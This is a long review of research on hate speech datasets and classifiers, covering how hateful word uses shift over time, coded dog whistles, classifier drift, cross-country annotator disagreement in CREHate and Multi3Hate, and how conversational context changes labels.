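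### How words gain and lose hateful uses

Understanding a post can also require knowing what was happening when it was written. The title of *Go eat a bat, Chang!* (2020), a study of anti-Chinese posts on Twitter and the anonymous forum 4chan, would have puzzled most readers in 2018. By April 2020, many people had heard that the new coronavirus might have come from a bat, and telling a Chinese person to eat one had become a way to blame them for the pandemic. The study found that new slurs emerged as the virus spread.

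Shen, He and colleagues (2022) followed the change for longer in *On Xing Tian and the Perseverance of Anti-China Sentiment Online*. They collected about 8 billion Reddit posts and 206 million posts from 4chan's politics board, /pol/, covering mid-2016 to March 2021. On /pol/, use of "chicoms", a contemptuous term for Chinese communists, rose 5.2-fold during the pandemic. On Reddit, which introduced a ban on hate speech in June 2020, it rose by 40%.

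The use of ordinary words changed too. Shen and colleagues trained software that places words close together if people use them in similar sentences. On /pol/ in 2016, "china" was close to "taiwan" and "asia", but by 2020 it was close to anti-Chinese slurs. No list of offensive words would catch this change, because "china" is the name of a country.

Other events had shorter effects. The team found 13 peaks in mentions of China or the Chinese, and each coincided with at least one news event. Some of these events, such as the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, had little to do with China. Peaks lasted an average of 2.8 days before the pandemic and 8 to 9 days during it. These figures measure attention, though, and a word can keep its hateful sense after people stop talking about the event. The data also end during the pandemic, so they can't be used to tell whether the new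 uses faded afterwards.

Hate doesn't always follow the news. In Ferrara's Singaporean comments, the amount of hate did not track the main events of 2025.

A word that gains a hateful sense usually keeps its old one. In Britain, "gammon" still means a kind of ham, but it has also become a political insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for such words among 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive language. They kept words that had both a harmless and a derogatory dictionary definition and that appeared in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then had two Gemini 3 models judge which words were hateful, once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. After a manual check, 19 words remained.

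Some of the 19 words named things before they became insults for people, such as "snowflake", "pansy" and "curry". Others began as names, such as "Karen", as occupations, or as neutral descriptions, including medical terms. The list is incomplete, since two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selections. It also contains no word that went from hateful to harmless. The team attributes this to the sources, because the old newspapers printed few insults and many of the modern posts come from extremist forums. Slurs do sometimes lose their force, for example when the people they target reclaim them, but HALTT can't show how often.

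New senses are probably uncommon in any one year. *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, 2022) compared tweets from 2019 and 2020 and found that only a few words had changed meaning. "Karen" was one of them. Dictionary.com dates its offensive sense, an entitled and often racist white woman, to 2020, so a classifier trained on labels from 2019 would have had little chance to learn it.

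### How much classifiers lose over time

Researchers usually test a classifier on randomly chosen posts from the same period as its training data, which hides any effect of time. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured this effect with 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which moderators had rejected 6.5%. They trained one classifier on comments from the whole period and another on the same amount of data from before November 2019, then tested both on comments from the last eight months. Classifiers trained on comments from before the pandemic did sharply worse on comments written during it, when most of the new words were about covid.

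Justen and colleagues distinguish two ways such a classifier can become outdated. In "virtual" drift, people write about new things in new words, but moderators would still judge the same comment the same way. In "real" drift, the moderators' judgement changes, perhaps because of a new law or a stricter manager. Either kind of drift can lower a classifier's score, but only virtual drift is a problem of missing knowledge.

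They also report results from an earlier Italian study, in which Florio and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on 4,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them month by month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, one classifier's F1 fell by 0.227 and the other's by 0.284.

Language models have this problem too, although one of the most striking results needs careful interpretation. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, all now old, on Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an F1 for hateful posts of 0.76 in the 2017 data but only 0.60 in the 2022 data. Its F1 for non-hateful posts was 0.74 in both years. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations between words.

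But the mix of posts also changed. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled anything hateful, so its F1 for non-hateful posts depends only on their share, p:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which means that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. When hate is rarer, a larger proportion of a classifier's flags are false alarms, so its F1 for hate falls even if the classifier is as good as before. Based on its scores, GPT-4o found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of the fall in F1 therefore came from the smaller share of hateful posts.

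A second experiment avoids this difficulty by using 341 pairs of sentences that are identical except that the second replaces one word with a newly coined equivalent, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, so a model should give them the same label. GPT-4o gave them different labels in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%.

Good results on older tests did not predict good results on the Singaporean posts. The rank correlations were slightly negative, from -0.15 to -0.28, but with so few models none was clearly different from zero.

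### Labelling old posts

AfriHate, released in 2025, contains tweets from 2012 to 2023, so annotators may have read some of them a decade after they were posted. An annotator may have forgotten a scandal or nickname that made a tweet hateful at the time. Or the annotator may read a newer meaning into it, just as a reader today might mistake a 2015 complaint about a neighbour called Karen for an insult to white women.

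Language models can make the second mistake too. Franzese and colleagues observe that models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. To reduce this bias, the team hid the word in one stage and showed the model only its dictionary definitions.

A fair test of late labelling would compare labels made the week a post was published with labels made years later. A difference between them wouldn't prove that anyone had forgotten a fact. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* notes that people's judgements are rarely consistent over time, so the same annotator might label a post differently on a second reading even if what they know hasn't changed. Annotators who could see each post's date would at least know which period's meanings to consider. CREHate avoided part of the problem by collecting local comments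 from 2020 or later.

### Coded words and dog whistles

Most people who write incomplete posts assume that their readers will understand, but the writer of a dog whistle hopes that some won't. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) defines a dog whistle as an expression with one meaning for a broad audience and another, often hateful, for a small in-group. In the paper's example, a speaker wants to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". Most listeners take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, but a few know that it means Jewish.

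Living in the writer's country does little to help a reader understand such a word, because most people there are also outside the community that uses it. That community may be a forum with members in a dozen countries.

Software has struggled for the same reason. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, recognised some types of dog whistle much better than others, and that toxicity detectors missed harmful posts containing dog whistles. According to *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist language, the model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues later used language models to separate coded uses from ordinary uses of the same words, and collected 16,550 coded examples.

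That approach starts from expressions somebody has already identified, and finding new ones is harder. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested the best systems then available on three collections of social media posts and found that none achieved meaningful results. The paper's own system, which combined a language model with a searchable database of posts, did better.

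Readers may be able to recognise a code word as hateful without already knowing it. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017) tested this in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*. Some extremists had begun to evade filters by replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "skypes" for Jews. The researchers chose ten words by hand, including an explicit slur and "water" as controls. For each word, they randomly drew five texts from each of three sources: an extremist network, tweets found with hate keywords, and ordinary tweets. Annotators who had not been told what the code words meant rated how likely each text was to be hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 4.

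| Source of texts | Responses | Alpha | F1 for hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist network | 52 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary tweets | 53 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Tweets found with hate keywords | 45 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

(The paper's abstract gives the alpha of 0.68 for the keyword tweets instead.) These scores are high for hate speech, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes infer hateful intent from context alone.

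The experiment was very small, however. The F1 scores come from combined judgements on ten words, and the precision and recall figures imply one wrong judgement for the extremist texts, one for the ordinary tweets and two for the keyword tweets. Two of the ten words were controls, which almost everyone rated correctly. Several others, such as "cockroaches" and "primitives", are insulting without any secret meaning. Some annotators may also have known the codes already.

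The surrounding text was often openly hostile as well. In one tweet, the writer complained about "worthless googles" and used a hashtag to tell them to go back to Africa, so any reader can tell that "googles" are people, and roughly which people. The comment about the "pikey" has a similar clue. The sentence about the cosmopolitan experiment doesn't, and neither does the rainbow comment, where a reader who doesn't know the local meaning finds an ordinary one that fits.

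## Not understanding a post and not agreeing about it

Two annotators may label a post differently because one lacks a fact that the other has, or because they apply different standards, meaning the thresholds and values by which they decide what is hateful. The labels alone don't show which of these happened, but it matters to anyone trying to improve a dataset. A dataset builder can give an annotator a missing fact, but more facts may not settle a difference in standards, which isn't clearly anyone's mistake.

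In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction between disagreement in belief, about how things are, and disagreement in attitude, about what to favour or oppose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, 2011). Two medical researchers may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works. Or they may agree about what two treatments would do but disagree about which disease deserves funding. Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve both kinds of disagreement.

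Annotators can also agree on a label while disagreeing about both what a post says and what hate speech is, because the two differences can cancel out. Suppose an annotator thinks that "pikey" means "dropout" but counts any contemptuous remark as hate. She will give the British comment the same label as an annotator who knows the word is an ethnic slur and counts only attacks on groups.

### An outsider with all the facts

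A British annotator might label the rainbow comment non-hate and then learn everything relevant about South Africa. If she changes her label to hate, she first chose non-hate because she lacked a fact. But she may now read the comment as a bitter remark about who holds power and still not think it attacks anyone for their race. In that case, she and the South African majority have different standards. Stevenson expected some disputes to persist in this way. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, an ethical dispute may remain unresolved even when people agree completely on the facts.

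This experiment is hard to run because somebody has to decide which facts count as relevant. The origin of "rainbow nation" clearly counts, and so does the fact that "pikey" is a slur, since that is part of the word's meaning. How most South Africans would label the comment is also a fact, but an annotator who knows it can copy the answer. A fair briefing would have to explain the comment without revealing how local readers would label it. Some local knowledge may not fit into a briefing at all. For example, people who grew up hearing a phrase used as a taunt might struggle to put into writing how much it hurts.

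New facts can also change a reader's standards. Stevenson held that beliefs and attitudes affect each other. An annotator who learns about apartheid to understand one comment may be quicker to see racism in the next.

Experimental evidence indicates that people don't keep facts and judgements separate. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed crowdworkers pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and comments from an online forum. One group said whether each item had certain features, such as a high sugar content. Another group read a rule against those same features and said whether the item broke it. Each item got answers from 20 people in each group, and there were 2,000 items of each type.

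People were less willing to say that an item broke a rule than to say that it had the forbidden features, so the first group's answers did not reliably predict the second group's. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for the comments and 15 to 20 points for the meals and dogs. Telling the first group what kind of situation the question concerned did not remove it. A dataset builder who asked annotators only whether a post names a group and whether it demeans that group, and then derived the label from their answers, might therefore count more posts as hate than annotators would if asked directly. But the difference was statistically significant for only 3.5% of individual comments, or about 10% after the researchers added the context.

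A dataset builder could still get a useful estimate of how much missing knowledge matters. A randomly chosen half of the outside annotators would read a short explanation of each post, and the other half would read an unrelated text of the same length. Any difference between the two groups' labels would be the effect of the explanation. Any remaining gap between the informed outsiders and the local annotators would come from different standards or from knowledge the explanation left out. CREHate did not include such a test, so its labels can offer only indirect evidence.

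### Are local labels the correct ones?

The argument for treating the local majority's label as correct and every other label as a misunderstanding depends on three premises.

It starts from the premise that nobody should rely on a label from an annotator who didn't understand the post. This is hard to dispute as a rule for building datasets. But such a label can still be right by luck, so the premise is a reason to distrust the label, not to reverse it. For example, a non-hate label for the ANC comment may be right even if the annotator knows nothing about the party's past.

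Local annotators usually understand local posts better than outside annotators do, and the argument depends on this. But people in the same country can understand a post differently. A Nigerian from Lagos and one from Kano may take "aboki" differently, and most people in any country don't know the code words its extremists use. An outside specialist may understand posts with those code words better than a local crowdworker.

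The most doubtful premise is that the standards of the place a post comes from should settle disagreements among people who understand it. One reason to accept this is that the people there have to live with the consequences. Another is that the definition of hate speech and the threshold for acting on it differ between legal systems, as *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, points out.

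The objection to relying on local readers' judgements is that a local majority may share the prejudice a post expresses. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study of readers in 21 countries, warns that defining harm by a society's own values can conflict with equity for marginalised groups within it.

One Singaporean comment in CREHate calls the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays sickening. Most annotators in Australia and Britain labelled it hate, but most in Singapore labelled it non-hate. An outsider needs little local knowledge to see that the comment generalises about an ethnic group. Malays make up roughly one in seven of Singapore's residents and nearly all are Muslim, but only about 5% of CREHate's Singaporean annotators were Muslim, so few Malays can have voted on the label. The Singaporean majority may have known something that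 makes the comment milder than it looks, or may have been more tolerant of a complaint about somebody else's group.

Dataset builders could instead defer to the people a post is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels from members of the targeted group should be the gold standard. For the comment about Malays, that rule might produce a different label from the Singaporean majority's. It doesn't guarantee a single answer, though, because members of a group often disagree about slurs and reclaimed words, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) stresses.

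The argument for using local annotators is therefore stronger for deciding what a post means than for deciding whether it is hateful. They are more likely to understand the post, but it doesn't follow that the majority of them judge it correctly.

### Several correct labels

A relativist would say that informed readers from two countries can label a post differently and both be right. On this view, "this is hateful" is always true or false by some standard, so it can be true by one country's standard and false by another's. Tersman (2026), in *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, describes a reply of this kind. On that reply, if a moral sentence has different truth conditions for two equally informed people, they are not genuinely disagreeing when one accepts it and the other rejects it.

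CREHate's instructions suit this view unusually well. Lee and colleagues told annotators to label posts from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see them. A Briton and a Singaporean labelling the same post were therefore answering different questions. An annotator could still answer wrongly by misjudging their compatriots or by misreading the post. For example, a British annotator who thinks the rainbow comment is about a colour has applied a British standard to a meaning the South African writer didn't intend.

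Stevenson's account also suggests why disputed labels are a practical problem. In his sense, people disagree only if at least one of them wants or needs to make their views match. Annotators never meet and have no need to agree. The conflict arises when a dataset builder wants one label for each post.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should first decide what the dataset is for. They accept that there is "no single objective truth" about what should count as hateful, and describe two ways to label posts. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset records the range of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one rule from detailed guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A researcher comparing attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels,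 while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

In prescriptive annotation, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive annotation, it may be a genuine difference of belief or an error, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. Missing knowledge is a problem for both kinds of dataset. A survey of opinions about a post is misleading if some respondents misread it, and annotators can't reliably apply a rule about attacks on ethnic groups if they don't recognise the group.

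To demonstrate the two approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

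Because the groups were random, they should have been about equally familiar with the tweets' references. Detailed guidelines still removed most of the disagreement, which suggests that it came mainly from different standards, unless the guidelines also explained unfamiliar words. The result may not hold for posts full of local references. The tweets came from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, which is probably mostly American, and 20 people who all miss a reference can follow the same guidelines and choose the same wrong label.

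The short definition made no clear difference. CREHate's annotators also had only a short definition and some examples, so they probably had to decide largely for themselves what counted as hate speech.

Disagreement about where to draw the line is also common in HateXplain, whose annotators chose between "hate", "offensive" and "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement in the dataset was between hate and offensive, whereas an even split across the three pairs of labels would give a third. Annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the offensive posts but only 35.5% of the normal ones. The paper attributes this to different thresholds for hatred, which is plausible, but missing knowledge can produce the same pattern. A reader who doesn't know the word "pikey", for example, would find the comment containing it merely offensive.

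### How much the country labels differ

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of CREHate's posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. The remaining 18% or so split three to two. Lee and colleagues found that any two countries gave the same label to 78.8% of the posts on average. Australia and Britain agreed most often, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, at 74.0%.

Some of this disagreement would occur even if nationality made no difference, because each country label depends on only five votes. To find out how much, the team drew two random groups of five from the 25 votes on each post, ignoring country, and compared their majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times for the whole dataset. The random groups agreed on an average of 81% of the posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Agreement between Australia and Britain was 3.2 standard deviations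 above that average, and agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 below it.

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the largest differences between countries. But the raw percentages exaggerate the effect of nationality. Random groups disagreed on about 19% of the posts, and the average pair of countries on about 21%. Whatever distinguished the national groups added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and about seven for Singapore and South Africa. Much of the rest comes from having five people vote on difficult posts.

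The team also ran McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements between two countries go mostly in one direction. In eight of the ten pairs, annotators in one country used the label "hate" significantly more often than those in the other. Different thresholds for hate would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if annotators who didn't understand a post tended to fall back on the same label.

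There is only weak evidence that culture explains the differences. Agreement was lower between countries that are further apart on an index of cultural distance (r = −0.66), but this correlation depends heavily on Singapore, because the four pairs that include it are much further apart on the index than the other six. Among those four pairs, Singapore and South Africa are the closest culturally, yet they agreed the least.

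Singapore was also the only country where the team recruited through Tictag. The recruitment platform can't explain all the differences between countries, because American annotators from Mechanical Turk and British ones from Prolific agreed more often than random groups did. But nationality also overlapped with race and religion. All the Singaporean annotators gave their race as Asian. About 77% of the South Africans were black and 76% were Christian, whereas 89% of the British were white and 62% had no religion. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), a later paper that uses CREHate, notes that when an American Christian man labels a post hateful, the reason could be his nationality, his religion or the combination. Lee and colleagues call their use of nationality as a proxy for culture a starting point, and suggest studying ethnic groups within countries.

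### "I don't know" answers

In CREHate, the clearest sign that annotators lacked the knowledge they needed is how often they chose "I don't know". The table gives the average share of these answers for each set of local comments.

| Comments from | Australian annotators | British annotators | Singaporean annotators | South African annotators | American annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
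| Australia | 4.8% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Britain | 5.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Singapore | 8.8% | 10.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| South Africa | 14.0% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 3.4% |

In all four countries that supplied comments, annotators chose "I don't know" least often for comments from their own country. The difference is largest for the South African comments, where Australians chose it more than three times as often as South Africans.

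The team recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, so the choice of platform can't explain that gap. South Africans also chose "I don't know" more often than Australians did for the Australian comments, so Australians weren't simply more willing to admit doubt.

People may also choose this answer when they understand a post but can't decide whether it is hateful. This answer was more common on posts that annotators from the same country had disagreed about, which fits that explanation. Perhaps people also have firmer opinions about their own country's quarrels. Still, missing knowledge seems the more likely reason for such a large gap on the same 150 comments.

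The percentages probably understate the problem. The guidelines encouraged annotators to choose hate or non-hate "as far as possible", and the opening page warned that if they repeatedly answered "I don't know", the team might reject their work, which on these platforms usually means no pay.

The country labels then omit the doubts that annotators did report. "I don't know" didn't count as a vote, so an Australian who guessed at a comment's meaning influenced Australia's label, but one who admitted not understanding it didn't.

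### Agreement on posts that outsiders don't understand

Labels from the five countries agreed slightly more on the South African comments than on any other set. If outsiders often failed to understand these comments, we might expect less agreement on them than on the others.

| Comments from | Average agreement between countries | F1 for hate | F1 for non-hate | Share of hate labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
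| Australia | 72.9% | 0.694 | 0.757 | 44% |
| Britain | 74.9% | 0.685 | 0.791 | 40% |
| Singapore | 78.3% | 0.658 | 0.839 | 32% |
| South Africa | 78.5% | 0.657 | 0.843 | 31% |

F1 here is computed with one country's labels as the correct answers and the other's as the predictions. The South African comments have the highest overall agreement but the lowest F1 for hate. The countries mostly agreed on which comments were harmless, but less on which were hateful.

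The last column is not from Lee and colleagues, but follows approximately from their figures. If two countries disagree on a share d of the comments and both say hate for a share h, then

F1 for hate = 2h / (2h + d)

For the South African comments, d is 21.5%, so h is about 20.5%. The average share of hate labels is h + d/2, or about 31%.

One possible explanation is that outsiders tend to label a comment non-hate when they don't understand it. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because a reader who misses an insult often finds a harmless meaning instead. If annotators in four countries all do this, their labels will match, and the high agreement will partly reflect their shared failure to understand the comments.

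The way the team selected the comments gives this explanation some support. The team had balanced the four sets so that local annotators labelled comments as hate equally often in each during the trial labelling. When annotators from all five countries labelled the comments, they found much less hate in the Singaporean and South African sets, which also drew the most "I don't know" answers from outsiders.

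Another possibility is that the local majorities found less hate in those sets once five people voted instead of two. Chance agreement is also more common when one label is rare, but this explains only part of the difference. Agreement is still about 0.50 for the South African comments and 0.45 for the Australian ones after correcting for chance with the shares in the table.

The explanation fits the rainbow comment, which only South African annotators labelled as hate, but not the ANC comment, which Singaporean annotators labelled as hate and South African annotators did not.

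Suvarna and colleagues also found that outsiders often err towards seeing too much harm. Their 828 annotators all lived in the United States, so "outsider" means someone who doesn't belong to the group a post targets. The 6,822 posts were machine-written statements about eight groups, and most came with a machine-written conversation. Members and non-members of the targeted group disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. For posts about women, Jews, black people and LGBTQ+ people, the more common disagreement was that non-members saw harm where members saw none. For posts about Asians, it was that non-members missed harm that members saw. The two kinds were roughly balanced for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims.

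These results may be compatible with the explanation for CREHate. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so every annotator knew which group to consider. Outsiders who can see that a post concerns a vulnerable group may call it harmful out of caution. They don't have that reason when they don't realise a post concerns any group, and the rainbow comment doesn't name one.

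CREHate's country labels could be used to test whether agreement on the South African comments hides outside annotators' failure to understand them. If it does, the labels from the four outside countries should match each other more often than they match South Africa's. Where they differ from South Africa's, the South African label should usually be the one marking the comment as hate.

### Memes labelled in five countries

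A second dataset avoids CREHate's mixture of platforms. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, compared labels from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China for 300 memes, each a picture with a short caption. They took the memes from an English-language website, machine-translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. They excluded captions with wordplay because it might not translate. At least five people per country, all recruited through Prolific, labelled each meme in their own language.

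All five countries gave the same label to 44% of the memes. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% on average, from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany. Random groups agreed on 79%, so the differences between countries are again larger than chance would produce, at least for the pairs that agreed least. Americans labelled 51% of the memes hate, and Chinese annotators 63%. Average agreement was 78% for memes about religion but 61% for memes about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on 42% of the memes about transgender people, which is eight of only 19 memes.

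One disputed meme has a caption about being just in time for New Year in Cologne. It was labelled hate only in Germany. Women reported hundreds of sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, and witnesses described many of the attackers as North African or Arab men. The assaults set off a bitter argument about Germany's refugee policy. A reader who doesn't know this sees a remark about a party. Translating the caption didn't help, because it doesn't mention the assaults.

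To find out why Americans and Indians disagreed so often, Bui and colleagues recruited seven people who spoke both Hindi and English, had been born in one country and lived in the other, and identified with both cultures. They explained each disagreement in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into six themes. Social norms and sensitivity about minorities together accounted for 53.6%. Historical and political context, together with stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, accounted for 31%. The rest were ambiguity (10.3%) and translation errors (5.2%).

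The themes don't divide neatly into differences in standards (the 53.6%) and missing knowledge (the 31%). Not recognising a stereotype is certainly missing knowledge. One participant explained that a meme relied on a stereotype about Asians that Americans would recognise but that doesn't exist in India. But the example for historical context is that the Cold War made it more acceptable for Americans to condemn Chinese communism as completely evil. Here history has shaped a standard, since an Indian could know all about the Cold War and still find the condemnation excessive.

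The examples for social norms are closer to pure differences in standards. In one, a meme criticises how a father treats his children. Indians and Americans would both understand it, but the participant thought Indians would find it insulting to the father because they accept his right to discipline his children, whereas Americans expect parents to follow society's rules.

People who know both countries gave these explanations, which is an advantage over CREHate, where two of its authors coded the reasons. But they were explaining other people's labels, and the original annotators might have given different reasons.

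### Moral values and nationality

The best evidence that standards vary comes from Davani and colleagues, who measured standards separately from the labels. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments, five of which were quality checks, and then answered a questionnaire about moral values.

Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and a group of East and Southeast Asian countries to 1.19 in the Arab region. Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who could see a definition of extremely offensive language.

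Two values partly accounted for the differences between regions. One was care, or concern about harming others, and the other was purity, or concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the figure was 0.05. The country averages themselves had no clear effect on the ratings. (Ferrara's finding that hateful comments in Singapore's different languages appeal to similar moral values is compatible with this, because it concerns the people who write hate rather than those who judge it.)

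The study is limited as evidence about hate speech because it measured offensiveness, a broader category, and found only a correlation between values and ratings. Nobody checked whether participants had understood the comments, so missing knowledge could account for some of the regional differences. This is less of a worry than in CREHate because the comments were not chosen for their local references.

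The most useful result for dataset builders may be that nationality explained little of the variation in ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of it, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Nationality is a poor guide to how easily someone takes offence but probably a much better guide to what they know, since most adults in Singapore have heard of 377A and most adults in Mexico have not. Recruiting annotators by country therefore makes more sense as a way to get posts understood than as a way to capture a national standard of hatefulness, which may barely exist.

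## Showing annotators and classifiers the surrounding conversation

When a post is missing context, the surrounding conversation is the easiest part to restore. Some researchers have had people label the same posts with and without the conversation, to see how many labels change. Others have trained one classifier on posts alone and another on posts with their context, to see which comes closer to human labels. Most of these experiments concern toxic or abusive language, both of which are broader categories than hate speech.

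### How many labels change

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) drew 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers saw each comment alone, while a separate group also saw the discussion's title and the comment being replied to. Three people in each group rated every comment. The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with the context, and four only without it.

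In one of those four, an editor seems to be asking about burning gay people. The parent comment shows that the editors are discussing how people might misread a flame on top of a gay pride emblem.

Because different people did the labelling, some labels would probably have changed even without the context, and the experiment had no control group for estimating how many. The team also collected labels for 20,000 other comments, half of them shown with context. Annotators labelled about 1.5% of the comments toxic with context and 0.6% without, which again suggests that context makes comments look more toxic.

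*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) found the opposite on Twitter. The study used 8,018 tweets from the dataset of Founta and colleagues, all with at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Native English speakers on Mechanical Turk labelled each tweet after reading the earlier ones. About three months later, people from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. They labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread, compared with 10% with it. At least 672 labels (8.4%) changed, and the true number is higher if any tweets were labelled abusive only when the thread was shown.

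Swearing accounted for much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it. In one tweet, the writer swears and says they are hanging up, which looks aggressive until you see that the previous tweet was a joke about making an angry phone call.

Menini and colleagues also report that annotators who saw the thread labeled 12% of tweets with one earlier tweet as abusive, compared with 6% of those with six or more. But the tweets from longer threads also looked less abusive on their own, at 14% compared with 20%. Seeing the thread lowered both figures by about eight points, so one earlier tweet made roughly as much difference as a long thread.

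Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, reported the largest effect. They collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit parent comments and replies by searching for hateful words in one or the other. Crowdworkers in the United States labelled the replies as hate, neutral or counter-hate (opposing the hate in another comment). Separate groups labelled them with and without seeing the parent comment, and 38.3% of the labels differed.

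That figure is so high partly because counter-hate is hard to recognise without seeing what it opposes. Of the replies labelled counter-hate when annotators saw the parent, only 26% had the same label without it. If we count both counter-hate and neutral as non-hate, the paper's figures imply that about 21% of the labels changed. Roughly 12% of the replies were labelled hateful only when annotators saw the parent, and 9% only when they didn't. (The paper's prose reverses some of these changes, but its table and examples are consistent.) In one reply labelled hateful only with the parent, the writer remarks that a brick is more effective, and the parent is about hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

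These studies disagree about the direction of the effect largely because they started with different posts. Only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments were labelled toxic without context, so 239 could become toxic but only 11 could become non-toxic. Context changed four of the 11 toxic labels (36%) and nine of the 239 non-toxic ones (4%). Chance probably explains part of this difference, since a rare label is more often a fluke. But the difference means that context could easily lower the number of toxic labels in a dataset with more toxic posts, as it did on Twitter, especially if many of those posts are friends swearing at each other.

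### Headlines and video titles

For a comment on the news, the headline is often the most useful context. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022) collected 56,869 replies to tweets in which five Argentine news outlets linked to articles mentioning the pandemic. Six native speakers of the local variety of Spanish labelled the replies. Because all of them could see the tweet and the article, the study can't show how many labels the context changed, but it does show how much context helped a classifier.

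The team trained a Spanish version of the language model BERT on the replies alone, on the replies with the outlet's tweet, and on the replies with both the tweet and the article. F1 for hateful replies was 0.655 without context, 0.697 with the tweet, and 0.681 with both. The abstract describes the 4.2-point gain from adding the tweet as a rise in macro F1, the average of the scores for hateful and non-hateful replies, but macro F1 rose by only 2.4 points.

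Pérez and colleagues also had the classifier identify which of eight characteristics a reply attacked and whether it called for action. Adding the outlet's tweet raised macro F1 on this task from 0.551 to 0.613, slightly more than the 5.5 points given in the abstract. The gain was 17 points for hatred of criminals and 12 for hatred of LGBTI people, but only two for insults about appearance and one for politics. Perhaps people who mock someone's weight usually mention it, whereas people who attack a suspect or a transgender person often don't identify the target as one, so readers have to learn that from the headline. For example, one reply encourages a footballer but calls the player "boy", which is hateful because the headline is about the first transgender woman to play in Argentina's professional tournament.

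In *KOLD*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested separately whether the title of a news article or video helps to detect offensive comments on it and whether it helps to identify their targets. KOLD, the Korean Offensive Language Dataset, contains 40,448 comments on news articles and YouTube videos, collected from March 2020 to March 2022. More than 3,000 annotators from a Korean crowdsourcing platform read comments alongside these titles and decided whether each comment was offensive, whether it targeted a group, and which group.

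The annotators also highlighted any words that identified the target. They found none in 55% of the comments aimed at a group. Jeong and colleagues suggest this is partly because Korean speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence.

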